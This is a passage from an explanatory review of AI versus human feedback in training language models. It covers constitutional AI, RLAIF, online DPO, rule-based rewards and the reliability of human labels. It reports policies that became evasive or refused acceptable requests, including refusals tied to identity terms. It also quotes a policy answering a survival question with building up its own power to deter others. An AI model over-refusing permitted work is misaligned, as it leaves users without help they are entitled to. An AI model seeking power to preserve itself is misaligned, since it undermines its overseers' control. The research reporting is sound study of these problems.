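| The 16 principles from 2022 | 97,706 | Level with the policy below | Highest | Highest |
| General principle | 97,706 | Level with the policy above | Slightly lower | Lower |
| General principle | None | Fell throughout training | Level with the first policy halfway through, then fell | Lowest |

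The second policy was nearly as harmless as the first, even though its AI labels covered only traits such as a desire for power or survival, not ordinary harms. The labeller's general knowledge of ethics seems to have carried over from one kind of question to another.

The third policy had the lowest predicted harm but eventually did worst with crowdworkers on harmlessness, because they were again told to penalize evasion. Here all three policies had the same starting model and prompts, so neither can explain the reversal. The ranking of the policies depends on whether evasive replies count as harmless. This makes it more likely that the instructions had a large effect on the 2022 results too.

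The third policy also complicates Anthropic's explanation of evasion. In 2022, Bai and colleagues attributed it to the instructions given to human labellers. But this policy learned only from AI labels, and after about 250 training steps it was opening many of its replies with phrases like "I am not designed to". Asked to choose between immortality and limitless power, it chose immortality at the start of training, but by step 250 it answered that such questions are best left to humans. Kundu and colleagues think the lack of helpfulness labels was the main cause. A policy apparently needs some other reward for engaging with the user, whether the harmlessness labels come from humans or AI.

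To compare general with specific principles, the researchers trained two reward models on the same questions and responses, changing only the labeller's principles. The specific principles did somewhat better on the traits they described, while the general ones did better on the crowdworkers' harmlessness pairs and on the 438 comparisons from 2022. The general principle was weakest on whether an assistant insists on having a personal identity, where it led to the right choice only about 60% of the time. One of the specific principles for this trait asks which response best fits the views of the philosopher Derek Parfit, and it's hard to see how a labeller would work that out from a principle about the good of humanity. The general principle was effective for recognizing the traits only when the reward model had 175B parameters.

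The policies also differed clearly on these traits. One of 65 test questions asked what the assistant would do if others might take away something essential to its survival. A typical reply from the ordinary constitutional AI policy included "Building up my own power to deter others". The second policy typically replied that it would not deceive or harm anyone to ensure its survival. The ordinary policy's harmlessness labels did not cover such questions, so part of this gap comes from the choice of training questions rather than the principle.

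Another part may come from a general reluctance to express preferences. When asked whether they would make a given statement, the policies trained on the general principle answered "No" to almost everything, including a statement about welcoming immigrants. Kundu and colleagues concluded that this type of test was not very useful for these policies. A policy that answers "No" to almost every statement will also answer "No" to statements about wanting power, so that answer is weak evidence that it has learned anything specific about power.

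None of the three policies learned from human harmlessness labels, so only the reward models allow a comparison with human feedback. The AI-trained reward model did better than the human-trained one on the crowdworkers' harmlessness pairs. This is better evidence for the quality of AI labels than the 2022 Elo scores, because it doesn't depend on differences between policies. However, the AI-trained model may have had an advantage on a test of harmlessness alone. It had no helpfulness labels to learn from, while the human-trained model had to learn both helpfulness and harmlessness, which conflict.

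### Which principles does a trained model follow?

A policy trained under a constitution may follow only some of its principles. Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested this in *C3AI*. They had Llama-3-8B label responses to 11,230 conversations from Anthropic's harmlessness data, using either 58 principles from Anthropic or a subset of 15. They trained an 8B policy on each set of labels, with a method that needs no separate reward model. For each of the 58 principles, another copy of Llama-3-8B then chose between the trained policy's responses to 300 test prompts and those of the model before this training.

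Averaged over all the principles, the trained policies won only about 46% of the time, so by this test they followed the constitution slightly less well than the untrained model. Results varied widely between principles. The policy trained on all 58 principles won 63% of comparisons on avoiding aggression and 62% on caution about medical advice, but only 25% on putting humanity first and 23% on ethical sensitivity. With 300 prompts, chance could account for a deviation of about six points from 50%, but these four results deviate by at least 12. Eight of the ten principles that this policy followed best tell the labeller what to avoid, while eight of the ten it followed worst describe something to aim for.

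Kyrychenko and colleagues found roughly the opposite when they tested how well principles reproduce human choices. Over 1,800 conversations, a labeller with a positively worded principle had 27% higher odds of picking the response that people had picked. That would raise label agreement from 55% to only about 61%. Still, choosing principles by label agreement could favour the wording that trained models follow least. Kyrychenko and colleagues suggest that models find concrete prohibitions easier to apply than abstract ideals.

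The gap between concrete and abstract principles may be partly due to the judge, though. On the harmlessness conversations, Llama-3-8B agreed with people only 56% of the time on average across 185 principles, which is not much better than guessing. A judge this weak may be unable to tell which of two responses puts humanity first, so the policies trained on its labels may have learned very little from the abstract principles. This would fit with Kundu and colleagues' finding that a principle about the good of humanity needed a very large reward model to work on subtle traits. Whether a stronger labeller would close the gap is still an open question.

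Even so, the training made the policies safer on standard benchmarks. The score for resisting jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, rose from 0.45 to 0.58 with the full constitution and to 0.68 with the 15 principles. The score for handling requests for misuse rose from 0.49 to about 0.70 with either constitution. The score for refusing harmless requests that merely look dangerous, where lower is better, fell from 0.56 to 0.42 with the full constitution and to 0.39 with the short one. Dropping about three quarters of the principles therefore barely reduced safety, and the shorter constitution did better on two of the three benchmarks.

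## How close are AI and human feedback when tested on the same tasks?

In Google's direct comparison, AI and human feedback produced about equally good models for summarization and helpful dialogue, and AI feedback produced better ones for harmless dialogue. Lee and colleagues had a language model judge pairs of responses that people had already judged, then trained separate reward models on the two sets of labels. This avoids most of the problems with Anthropic's 2022 comparison, where the models trained with AI feedback also had a different starting point and probably more labels.

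The result is odd, though, because on all three tasks the reward model trained on AI labels was worse at predicting human choices. A later Google experiment suggests that the reward models limited the gains from both kinds of feedback, which would make a tie more likely. For harmlessness, nobody also checked whether the policy had become safer just by refusing more requests.

### Results on the three tasks

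The labeller was PaLM 2 Large, a 2023 model that Google had tuned to follow instructions but had not trained with reinforcement learning. The policies and reward models all started from the much smaller PaLM 2 Extra-Small.

For summarization, Lee and colleagues used OpenAI's dataset of 92,000 human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. For the two dialogue tasks, they used Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness sets, each with over 40,000 training pairs. They trained one policy on human labels and another on AI labels for each task.

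Raters then judged about 2,000 sets of responses, with three raters for each set. For summarization and helpfulness, they ranked the responses from best to worst without ties. For harmlessness, they marked each response as harmful or harmless.

| | Summarization | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label agreement, best prompt | 78.0% (clear-cut pairs only) | 69.1% | 72.1% |
| Reward-model accuracy, human labels | 79.3% | 76.0% | 72.1% |
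| Reward-model accuracy, AI labels | 74.2% | 67.8% | 69.7% |
| Outcome measure | Win rate over SFT | Win rate over SFT | Harmless rate (SFT: 64%) |
| Policy trained on human labels | 73% | 64% | 76% |
| Policy trained on AI labels | 71% | 63% | 88% |
| Human labels, corrected for length | 61% | 61% | 78% |
| AI labels, corrected for length | 59% | 61% | 91% |
| AI against human, head to head | 50% | 52% | Not tested |
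| Head to head, corrected for length | 47% | 50% | Not tested |

The differences between AI and human feedback on summarization and helpfulness are not statistically significant, but the 12-point lead on harmlessness is. The 2,000 sets covered about seven separate comparisons, so each comparison probably had around 300 sets, and chance could shift a win rate by about five points. The results on summarization and helpfulness therefore rule out a large advantage for human labels, but not an advantage of a few points.

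Label agreement on summarization looks higher than on the other tasks partly because the test was easier. OpenAI's labellers had recorded how confident they were in each choice, and Lee and colleagues measured agreement only on pairs where the labeller strongly preferred one summary. They didn't filter the dialogue tasks this way. They compare the resulting 78% agreement with an estimate that people agree with each other 73–77% of the time on this dataset, but that estimate isn't limited to clear-cut pairs.

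Response length explains a lot of the improvement over SFT in summarization. The SFT summaries averaged 132 characters, against 161 for the policy trained on human labels and 164 for the one trained on AI labels, and raters often prefer longer text. To correct for this, the researchers fitted a logistic regression that predicts which response wins from the ratio of the two lengths, then used it to estimate the win rate at equal length. The correction lowered the AI-labelled policy's win rate against SFT from 71% to 59%, removing more than half of its lead over an even split. Some of the lead it removed may have been genuine, since a longer summary can include more of the post. The comparison between AI and human feedback barely changed, because both made the summaries longer by about the same amount.

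Lee and colleagues also read the summaries and noticed that the policy trained on human labels sometimes invented plausible details, such as an author's age. The policy trained on AI labels wrote more run-on sentences and tended to end with questions that were not in the post, such as "How do I get over this?" When raters blindly ranked 70 examples for accuracy, coverage and coherence, they found no significant difference between the two policies. The policy trained on AI labels also made factual errors. One summary that the paper presents as good gives the price of a used computer as 7,000 kr, but the computer cost 5,000 and the other 2,000 was for a monitor.

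The policies trained on human labels also involved some AI feedback. Each training run produced several candidate versions, and the researchers chose the final one using a language model's judgments and their own reading of a dozen examples. This could have favoured text that language models rate highly in both groups of policies.

The comparison used equal numbers of AI and human labels, so AI feedback got no benefit from being cheaper. Lee and colleagues estimated that, at 2023 prices, labelling a pair of summaries with GPT-4 cost about $0.06, including chain of thought and a second run with the summaries in reverse order. A human label cost about $0.67.

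### Why didn't the more accurate reward models lead to better policies?

Reward models trained on human labels were more accurate than those trained on AI labels, by 5.1 points on summarization, 8.2 on helpfulness and 2.4 on harmlessness. Yet the policies trained with human and AI feedback tied on summarization and helpfulness, and the policy trained with AI feedback won on harmlessness. Part of the accuracy gap is probably due to the test labels coming from the same pool of people as the human training labels.

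This can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy also didn't predict which of two AI-labelled policies did better. Lee and colleagues trained two summarization policies that differed only in the prompt given to the labeller. One prompt just asked which summary was better. The other explained in detail what makes a good summary and asked for chain of thought. The simple prompt produced the more accurate reward model (77.9% against 74.2%), but raters preferred the policy from the detailed prompt 59% of the time, or 55% after correction for length.

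The paper has results for four sets of summarization labels. Where the table gives two win rates, they come from separate comparisons, so the difference between them gives a rough idea of the noise.

| Labels | Label agreement | Reward-model accuracy | Win rate over SFT | Corrected for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | – | 79.3% | 73%, 74% | 61%, 67% |
| PaLM 2 Large, simple prompt | 76.1% | 77.9% | 63% | 59% |
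| PaLM 2 Large, detailed prompt | 78.0% | 74.2% | 71%, 67% | 59%, 63% |
| PaLM 2 Extra-Small, detailed prompt | 62.7% | 66.4% | 68% | 59% |

The least accurate reward model, at 66.4%, led to a policy that beat SFT about as often as the others did. Label agreement doesn't reliably predict win rate here either. Of the two prompts, the one with higher agreement also had the higher win rate, though their agreement differed by only two points. With the smaller labeller, agreement fell by 15 points but win rate fell by only three (Lee and colleagues give p = 0.07 for the difference in win rate).

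Accuracy can mislead partly because it only measures whether the reward model puts two responses in the right order, while the policy also learns from the size of the gap between their scores. Google used a version of reinforcement learning called REINFORCE, which raises or lowers the probability of a response in proportion to how far its reward is above or below the policy's usual reward.

Suppose the policy writes four responses to a prompt. One reward model ranks them all correctly, with scores of 0.03, 0.02, 0.01 and 0. Another gives them 3, 1, 2 and 0, which swaps the middle two. The first model gets all six pairs right and the second gets five, but the best response scores 0.015 above the average under the first model and 1.5 above it under the second. The less accurate model therefore pushes the policy towards the best response a hundred times as hard.

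More training would not necessarily make up for this, because the policy also pays a penalty for moving away from the SFT model. Lee and colleagues maximized

$$0.95 \times \text{reward} - 0.05 \times \text{KL penalty}$$

The best possible policy under this objective multiplies the SFT model's odds of choosing one response over another by $e^{19d}$, where d is the difference between their rewards. The odds rise by a factor of about 1.2 when d is 0.01 and about 180 million when d is 1, although real training would stop long before the odds rose 180 million times.

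*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* proves a general version of this. A perfectly accurate reward model that gives a policy's responses nearly identical scores can train that policy arbitrarily more slowly than a much less accurate reward model. This might explain the result with the two prompts. Chain of thought tends to push labels towards 0 or 1, so the reward model trained on those labels may have learned wider gaps between scores. Lee and colleagues did not report how widely the rewards varied, so this is only a guess. Wider gaps aren't always better, since Anthropic had to clamp its chain-of-thought labels to stop its policies from becoming extreme.

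Other work has also found that a reward model's accuracy is a poor predictor of how well the resulting policy performs. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between the two. *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024) found that the best policies came from reward models of moderate accuracy. Accuracy is still useful, because more accurate reward models are usually less prone to reward hacking. But an eight-point gap in accuracy on held-out human labels is weak evidence that human feedback will produce a more helpful model.

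### Training without a reward model

Direct RLAIF, where the labeller scores each new response during training, did better than training a reward model on the same labeller's choices. Lee and colleagues compared the two methods on summarization, with PaLM 2 Extra-Small as the labeller. The direct policy beat SFT 74% of the time, compared with 68% for the reward-model policy, and raters preferred the direct policy in 60% of head-to-head comparisons. After correction for length, the direct policy still beat SFT 65% of the time, compared with 59% for the reward-model policy, and won 56% of the head-to-head comparisons.

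On helpfulness, raters preferred direct RLAIF to SFT 66% of the time, even though the labeller and the starting policy were the same model. The small labeller's win rate against SFT was at least as high as that of PaLM 2 Large when its labels were used to train a reward model, but raters never compared the two resulting policies with each other.

The researchers suggest that direct RLAIF does better because it doesn't use a reward model. A reward model may lose some of the labeller's judgment when it learns from the labels, and it becomes outdated as the policy changes. But direct RLAIF also asks the labeller for a score from 1 to 10 instead of a choice between two responses, which could account for some of the gain.

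A second Google team, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), found a much larger effect in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*. They used the same three tasks, with PaLM 2 Large as the labeller and PaLM 2 Extra-Small as the policy. At each training step, the current policy wrote two responses, the labeller picked one, and DPO updated the policy immediately. This is called *online* DPO because the labels always apply to the current policy's responses. Ordinary, or offline, DPO uses a fixed set of labels, which in this case came from people.

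On summarization, raters comparing four methods chose online DPO 58% of the time, offline DPO 7%, RLHF 6% and RLAIF 3%, and the remaining 26% were ties. RLHF and RLAIF were again close to each other, but both were far below online DPO, which trained the same small policy with labels from the same AI labeller. Something else in the pipeline was evidently limiting both RLHF and RLAIF, so their similar results are weaker evidence about the quality of the labels than they seem.

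Guo and colleagues think the reward model was a large part of the problem. They ran online DPO using the RLAIF reward model instead of PaLM 2 Large to choose between responses. This version did better than RLAIF, but won less than 30% of comparisons against online DPO with PaLM 2 Large, with Gemini Pro, another Google model, as the judge. Both online DPO runs used the same training algorithm, so the reward model must account for this loss.

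Online DPO also beat offline DPO with human labels on all three tasks. Raters scored responses from 1 to 5:

| Task | Online DPO, AI labels | Offline DPO, human labels | Raters preferred AI / human / tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization | 3.95 | 3.46 | 64% / 8% / 29% |
| Helpfulness | 4.08 | 3.44 | 59% / 20% / 21% |
| Harmlessness | 4.41 | 3.57 | 60% / 4% / 36% |

The advantage of AI feedback here may come more from speed and cost than from judgment. The human labels were for older responses, often from other models, and nobody tested what would happen if people labelled the policy's new responses throughout training, so the result doesn't show that the AI labels were better. Such a test would be very expensive, since Guo and colleagues needed about 2,000 steps, or around 256,000 samples, to visibly change the policy's behaviour. A language model can label that many responses during training,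 which a team of people usually can't.

Online DPO also made responses much longer. The researchers grouped summaries by length, and online DPO still scored higher than the other methods in each group. For helpfulness, they trained two more policies with a labeller told to prefer "helpful and short" or "helpful and very short" responses. Average length fell from about 120 tokens to 90 and 40, and human ratings fell from 4.08 to 3.72 and 3.26, the last barely above the SFT model's 3.19. Either raters simply prefer longer responses, or 40 tokens was too short to include most of what made the responses helpful.

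### Labeller size and prompting

Lee and colleagues found that agreement with human labels rose from 62.7% with PaLM 2 Extra-Small to 73.8% with Small and 78.0% with Large. They measured this only for summarization, so it isn't evidence that larger PaLM 2 models are better at judging harm or helpfulness. Position bias probably explains part of the rise, because when the researchers swapped the order of the two responses, Extra-Small chose the same position again in 56% of pairs, compared with 21% for Small and 18% for Large.

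Guo and colleagues trained summarization policies with labellers of the same three sizes, so their results can be compared with these. The win rates are for online DPO, as judged by Gemini Pro.

| Labeller | Label agreement | Win rate over SFT | Win rate over RLHF | Win rate over RLAIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 Extra-Small | 62.7% | 82% | 50% | 41% |
| PaLM 2 Small | 73.8% | 87% | 64% | 52% |
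| PaLM 2 Large | 78.0% | 95% | 87% | 82% |

Agreement rose mostly between Extra-Small and Small, but the policy improved mostly between Small and Large, where a four-point increase in agreement went with a 24-point increase in the win rate over RLHF. The two teams used slightly different prompts, and Gemini Pro may share some of PaLM 2 Large's preferences. But human raters confirmed the overall pattern. They gave the policy trained with the Extra-Small labeller 3.41 out of 5, about the same as RLHF at 3.38, and the policy trained with the Large labeller 3.95.

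This looks quite different from Lee and colleagues' experiment with a reward model, where replacing the Large labeller with an Extra-Small one reduced the win rate over SFT only from 71% to 68%. The reward model was itself Extra-Small, which probably limited how much it could learn from the larger labeller. The two labellers differed by 15 points in agreement, but the reward models trained on their labels differed by only eight points in accuracy. A developer who pays for a better labeller may therefore gain little if the policy is trained with a small reward model.

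The choice of prompt made less difference than model size. Lee and colleagues tried 11 prompts for summarization and 10 for each dialogue task, and the best prompt beat the simplest by 1.9 points on summarization, 1.3 on helpfulness and 2.7 on harmlessness. They chose the best prompts using the same 3,000 to 4,000 pairs on which they reported the results, so some of these gains could be luck.

Chain of thought helped on summarization with both the simple and the detailed instructions. On the dialogue tasks, it raised agreement by just over a point with the simple instructions and made almost no difference with the detailed ones. The best harmlessness prompt didn't use it. The reasoning could also be wrong. In one case, the labeller rejected a summary for claiming that the author's girlfriend had graduated from college, when the summary mentioned her "lack of college graduation".

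Worked examples raised agreement on harmlessness from 69.4% to 72.1%, but slightly lowered it on helpfulness and summarization. With eight examples, agreement on summarization fell from 77.4% to 69.8%. Lee and colleagues suggest that the labeller already understood these two tasks well enough, so the examples were only a distraction. This seems unlikely for helpfulness, because a small reward model trained on human labels predicted 76% of human choices there, seven percentage points more than PaLM 2 Large with its best prompt. The human labels therefore followed some pattern that the labeller was missing. One or two examples may have been too few to show it.

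Averaging over several chains of thought, which had helped slightly in Anthropic's 2022 tests, lowered agreement with humans. With 16 samples, agreement fell from 78.0% to between 76.2% and 72.8%, with larger drops when the sampling was more random, probably because the reasoning was worse. In one example, the labeller credited the wrong summary with naming Giardia as the parasite that some kittens had. But averaging is mainly meant to improve the labels' confidence, which agreement doesn't measure. The averaged labels could still be useful, since Lee and colleagues did not test them by training a policy.

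### Did the harmless policy just refuse more?

The 88% harmless rate could come from a policy that refuses too much, since a policy that refused everything would score close to 100%. Lee and colleagues did not report how helpful the harmless policies were or how often they refused, and the win rates for helpfulness come from separate policies trained on different data. They prompted the labeller only to choose the more harmful response, which gave it no reason to prefer a useful answer over a refusal.

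*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) reports that a policy trained on human safety labels at OpenAI refused every acceptable request in the test set, while scoring perfectly on safety. The problem was that only a third of the training data for acceptable requests included an example of a bad refusal, so the reward model was trained on many more highly rated refusals than poorly rated ones, even though the labellers hadn't done anything obviously wrong. The safety data made up only 1% of the reward model's training data. The researchers fixed the worst of the problem by adding refusals as bad examples for the acceptable requests, and used the retrained policy as their human-feedback baseline.

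They compared it with a form of AI feedback that breaks the judgment into small questions. A language model reads each response and gives the probability that it contains an apology, complies with the request, uses judgmental language, and so on. The reward adds these probabilities to the score from a reward model that people had trained for helpfulness only:

$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{helpful}} + \sum_i w_i \, p_i$$

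where $p_i$ is the probability that statement i is true of the response and $w_i$ is its weight. The weights come from examples written by a language model, and are chosen so that an ideal response scores higher than a preachy refusal or a response with forbidden content. People labelled only 518 responses for this method, which the researchers used to improve the questions.

Researchers on the team then judged responses without knowing which policy had written them:

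| Policy | Responses without unsafe content | Acceptable requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Trained for helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| With human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% |
| With AI safety feedback | 97.3% | 97.0% |

Here, unlike in Google's result, human feedback produced the safer policy, but that policy also refused 15% of acceptable requests. Mu and colleagues found the same pattern on 790 unsafe prompts from real chatbot conversations. On an automatic measure, 99.8% of responses from the policy trained on human labels were safe, compared with 96.0% with AI feedback and 69.3% with no safety training.

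The paper's headline figure, an F1 score combining the two columns, is 97.1 for AI feedback and 91.7 for human feedback. But the policy with no safety training scores 95.8, also higher than human feedback. A developer who considers an unsafe response much worse than an unnecessary refusal would not rank the policies this way. The results do support the claim that AI feedback gave up a little safety and avoided most of the unnecessary refusals.

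The design of the training probably mattered as much as who did the judging. As in direct RLAIF, the AI feedback scored whatever the policy wrote during training, so it penalized an unnecessary refusal as soon as one appeared. The human labels instead trained a reward model, which could learn only from the refusals in its training data. The detailed rules on which requests to refuse and how probably don't explain much of the gap, because the human labellers had worked with similar rules for months.

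Mu and colleagues also tested graders of four sizes. Accuracy on the small questions rose with size, from 44%, which is worse than a coin flip, to 68%, 75% and 94%. In the trained policies, however, larger graders left safety about the same and mainly reduced unnecessary refusals, which a harmless rate like Google's does not measure.

Adding the AI feedback to a reward model trained on human safety labels also helped. In tests on a smaller policy, it raised the share of acceptable requests that the policy answered from 75% to 92%, but lowered the share of safe responses from 99% to 96%. Lee and colleagues had found no gain from combining the two kinds of feedback on summarization. A policy trained with both kinds of labels beat SFT 71% of the time, compared with 74% for one trained with human labels alone, and raters had no significant preference between the two policies. In that experiment,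 the humans and the AI answered the same question, whereas OpenAI's rules corrected a specific fault in the human data.

### Open-ended instructions and newer labellers

Human labels worked better than AI labels in *AlpacaFarm* (2023), which trained models to follow general instructions. People preferred the SFT model's responses to those of a reference model 44% of the time. Training with human labels raised this to 55%, while training with GPT-4 labels raised it to 50%, about half the improvement. Labels from AlpacaFarm's standard simulated annotators, which were noisier than GPT-4 alone, led to 43%, no better than SFT. The simulated labels were still good enough to show which training methods work best, because the methods ranked in the same order when retrained on human labels.

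These experiments also differ in how large the labeller is relative to the policy. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) argues that the gains from AI feedback may largely come from using a labeller stronger than the model that wrote the SFT data.

These experiments all date from 2023 and 2024, and their labellers are now several generations old. In a 2026 review, Liu and colleagues still cite Google's comparison to support the claim that AI feedback can match human feedback on summarization and dialogue. A newer labeller would probably agree with people more often than PaLM 2 Large did. The benefit to the trained model would depend on whether it learns from the labeller directly or through a small reward model.

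## How reliable are the human labels used as the standard?

Label agreement and reward-model accuracy are both scored with a person's choice as the right answer. But the people who labelled the main datasets agreed with each other, or with the researchers who hired them, on only about 63% to 77% of pairs. Their labels are good enough to train a reward model, because random errors largely cancel out. They are a poor standard for judging AI labellers, though, because an AI labeller can disagree with people on more than a quarter of pairs and still be right more often than they are.

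### The agreement ceiling

Suppose every pair has one correct choice. A human labeller picks it with probability h and an AI labeller with probability a, and their errors are independent, so a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other no more or less likely. The two agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$\text{agreement} = ah + (1-a)(1-h)$$

If the AI labeller is right 90% of the time (a = 0.9) and the human labels are right 75% of the time (h = 0.75), the two agree 70% of the time (0.675 + 0.025). Even a perfect AI labeller would reach only 75% agreement, because it would disagree with every human error. Agreement also understates improvement, since with these human labels a ten-point gain in the AI labeller's accuracy raises agreement by only five points.

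The formula can also give a labeller's accuracy from people's accuracy and how often the two agree. Lee and colleagues' labeller agreed with people on 72% of harmlessness pairs. If those people were right 90% of the time, the labeller was right about 78% of the time. If they were right 75% of the time, it was right about 94% of the time. The same 72% agreement could therefore come from a labeller that is clearly worse than people or clearly better.

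*The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) similarly argues that when labels are only 60% certain, any classifier, human or machine, can expect to score about 60% and has almost no chance of scoring above 80% on a test of 100 or more items. Such a test may not distinguish experts from non-experts.

### Habits that a reward model can learn

A model's errors are often not independent of the errors in the human labels used to test it, particularly if it is a reward model trained on human labels. Bai and colleagues noticed that Anthropic's crowdworkers often preferred responses containing web links that didn't work. A reward model can learn this preference and then score well on test labels from the same workers.

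Suppose the worse response contains a convincing but dead link in 20% of pairs. Workers choose correctly in 30% of these pairs and in 80% of the others, so they are right 70% of the time overall. A perfect AI labeller would agree with them on 70% of pairs. A reward model that had learned what workers usually choose would fall for every dead link and be right on only 80% of pairs, yet it would agree with the workers on 78%. In general, correlated errors add a term to the formula:

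$$\text{agreement} = ah + (1-a)(1-h) + 2c$$

where c is the probability that both labellers are right, minus ah. In this example c is 0.08, which adds 16 points.

A shared habit can also be good judgment, such as noticing that a fluent response misses the point of the question, but it raises agreement whether it is good or bad.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, found signs that a reward model trained on the summary dataset Google later used had learned to favour length. They had labellers improve summaries with small edits, then tested whether other people and the reward model preferred the edited versions. People did so 84% of the time and the reward model 83%. When the edit made the summary shorter, people preferred it 76% of the time and the reward model only 63%. The reward model's much larger drop suggests that it had exaggerated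 a mild human preference for length, although shorter versions may also be harder to recognize as better.

### How often people agree

Stiennon and colleagues worked hard to get consistent labels. They trained their labellers on pairs they had already judged themselves, answered the labellers' questions in a shared chat room, and dismissed the weakest performers. Bai and colleagues were much less strict. They evaluated their crowdworkers mainly on how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, and didn't check their choices. About 20 of these workers produced roughly 80% of the data, so one person's habits can affect thousands of labels.

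The last column of the table gives the accuracy that each figure would imply if both sides were equally accurate and made independent errors.

| Task | Who was compared | Agreement | Implied accuracy of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries (Stiennon and colleagues) | Labellers with each other | 72% | 83% |
| Summaries (Stiennon and colleagues) | Labellers with researchers | 77% ± 2 | 87% |
| Summaries (Stiennon and colleagues) | Researchers with each other | 73% ± 4 | 84% |
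| Following instructions (Ouyang and colleagues) | Labellers who produced training data | 72.6% ± 1.5 | 84% |
| Following instructions (Ouyang and colleagues) | A separate group of labellers | 77.3% ± 1.3 | 87% |
| Helpful and harmless dialogue (Bai and colleagues) | Crowdworkers with researchers | 63% | 75% |

Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers agreed on only 63% of comparisons, even though the dataset left out every comparison where the worker reported only the weakest preference. If the researchers were always right, the crowdworkers were right 63% of the time.

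An AI labeller can agree with a person more often than two people agree with each other, although human agreement is often quoted as the limit. Two people who agree on 72% of pairs may each be right on 83% of them, and a perfect labeller would then agree with each person 83% of the time. PaLM 2 Large's 78% on summaries slightly exceeds the human figures of 73–77%, but the model may still have had room to improve. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* cites a similar result in which models scored 67% on a task where people scored 57%.

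Much of the disagreement about summaries seems to be random error. When Stiennon and colleagues took the most common choice of three labellers, agreement with researchers rose from 72% to 77%. If the labellers' errors were independent, it would be expected to rise to 78%, which is almost the same. The researchers agreed with each other on 65% to 80% of pairs, depending on difficulty, but on about 95% when they discussed the pairs. Some of that increase may come from researchers persuading each other, but they probably also noticed details they had missed.

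Other pairs have no obvious right answer. In one post, a woman whose mother left when she was 14 worries that she will cry while trying on wedding dresses with her future mother-in-law. One summary says that she has doubts about trying on dresses, which she never says. The other says only that she might cry and offend her mother-in-law, which is accurate but misses most of the post. Four labellers chose the first summary and three chose the second. If the dataset had recorded only one of these votes, the "correct" answer would have depended on whose vote it was.

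Identifying pairs that people disagree on takes many raters. If people would split 70 to 30 on a pair, three raters will all choose the same response 37% of the time, and the pair will look uncontested. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026), which deals with emotion labels, states that estimates of disagreement from a few annotations are biased, and so are the accuracy ceilings based on them.

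Noisy labels are useful for training. Stiennon and colleagues found that low-confidence labels improved the reward model less than confident ones, but leaving them out made it worse. Removing workers who often disagreed with the researchers didn't help either. Bai and colleagues compared labels on about 320 pairs and found that their largest reward model matched the researchers' labels slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. The model was trained on crowdworkers' labels, but it had probably averaged out some of their mistakes. Bai and colleagues suspect the sample was unrepresentative, so the result is only suggestive.

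### What the harmlessness data contains

Anthropic's public helpful-and-harmless dataset supplied the dialogue labels for Google's experiments. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, audited it by reading about 4,200 of the 42,000 responses that workers had preferred as less harmful:

- 11.8% were acceptable, meaning that the assistant refused or explained the problem with the request.
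- 44.5% were harmless only because the model failed, for example by repeating the question or producing nonsense.
- 43.7% were harmful and had won because the alternative was worse.

The audit is mainly evidence that the responses were bad, not that 88% of the labels were wrong. Workers compared two responses, so a worker who picked the less harmful of two harmful responses labelled the pair correctly. An AI labeller would have had to choose between the same poor responses, so replacing the human labels would not have fixed the dataset.

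The audit still helps explain why agreement on this data is low. Some of the supposedly provocative prompts were innocent, such as one that asked the assistant what it would write if it were eating alphabet soup. A labeller asked which of two answers to that question is more harmful may choose almost arbitrarily. When one response is nonsense and the other is mildly offensive, the choice depends on how much the labeller cares about usefulness, which Anthropic's instructions for harmlessness did not mention. The audit's own categories are also partly subjective. Only one of its researchers read each conversation, and they counted flat refusals as acceptable, whereas Anthropic later told its raters to mark them down.

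Chehbouni and colleagues also trained three small, older models on the data with DPO. The models refused almost nothing when trained on the helpfulness data alone. They refused 44% to 63% of unsafe prompts when trained on the full dataset, but also 16% to 34% of safe ones. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of one model's outputs, up from 0.1%, often in statements that it didn't understand the question. The model had apparently learned to imitate the failed responses that workers preferred to toxic ones.

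That model, a version of GPT-2, refused 92% of safe prompts that mentioned African Americans and 88% of those that mentioned Hispanic people, compared with 30% for "young" and 20% for "older". Terms for some minorities, such as "Muslim" and "Jewish", are more common in the harmlessness half of the dataset, so a model can learn to associate those words with refusing. Removing every prompt containing one of 50 identity terms from the dataset reduced the GPT-2 model's refusals of safe prompts from 34% to 23%, but also reduced its refusals of unsafe prompts from 61% to 49%. A second model refused about as many safe prompts as before, so identity terms explain only part of the problem. Current models would probably learn subtler patterns from the same data.

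### Disagreement between groups of raters

The ceiling formula assumes that one choice is correct, but people who understand a safety label can still disagree about what is harmful. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, distinguish three causes of disagreement: raters who misunderstand the task, ambiguous instructions, and differing values. Training raters better would fix only the misunderstandings.

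They looked for all three in a dataset of 350 chatbot conversations, each labelled by 123 raters and by safety experts. For each rater, they trained a simple model to predict that rater's labels from features of the conversation, such as a user asking for advice or the chatbot changing the subject. They then compared each model's rules with those of a model trained on the expert labels.

Some raters misunderstood the task and called a conversation unsafe because the user said something harmful, although they were asked to judge only the chatbot's response. Others objected when the chatbot responded to a harmful remark by changing the subject without challenging it, or by asking a friendly follow-up question. The experts considered these responses safe, but Oesterling and colleagues think the raters' objections were reasonable, since the instructions didn't make clear how to judge such responses.

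Ratings also differed between demographic groups. In one conversation, a user claimed that the Earth is flat and surrounded by an ice wall, and the chatbot replied kindly before asking whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Millennials tended to call this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. College-educated raters objected to a chatbot recommending tea for a cough, while raters with a high-school education or less did not. Each example comes from a single conversation, and the researchers don't claim that age or education caused the differences.

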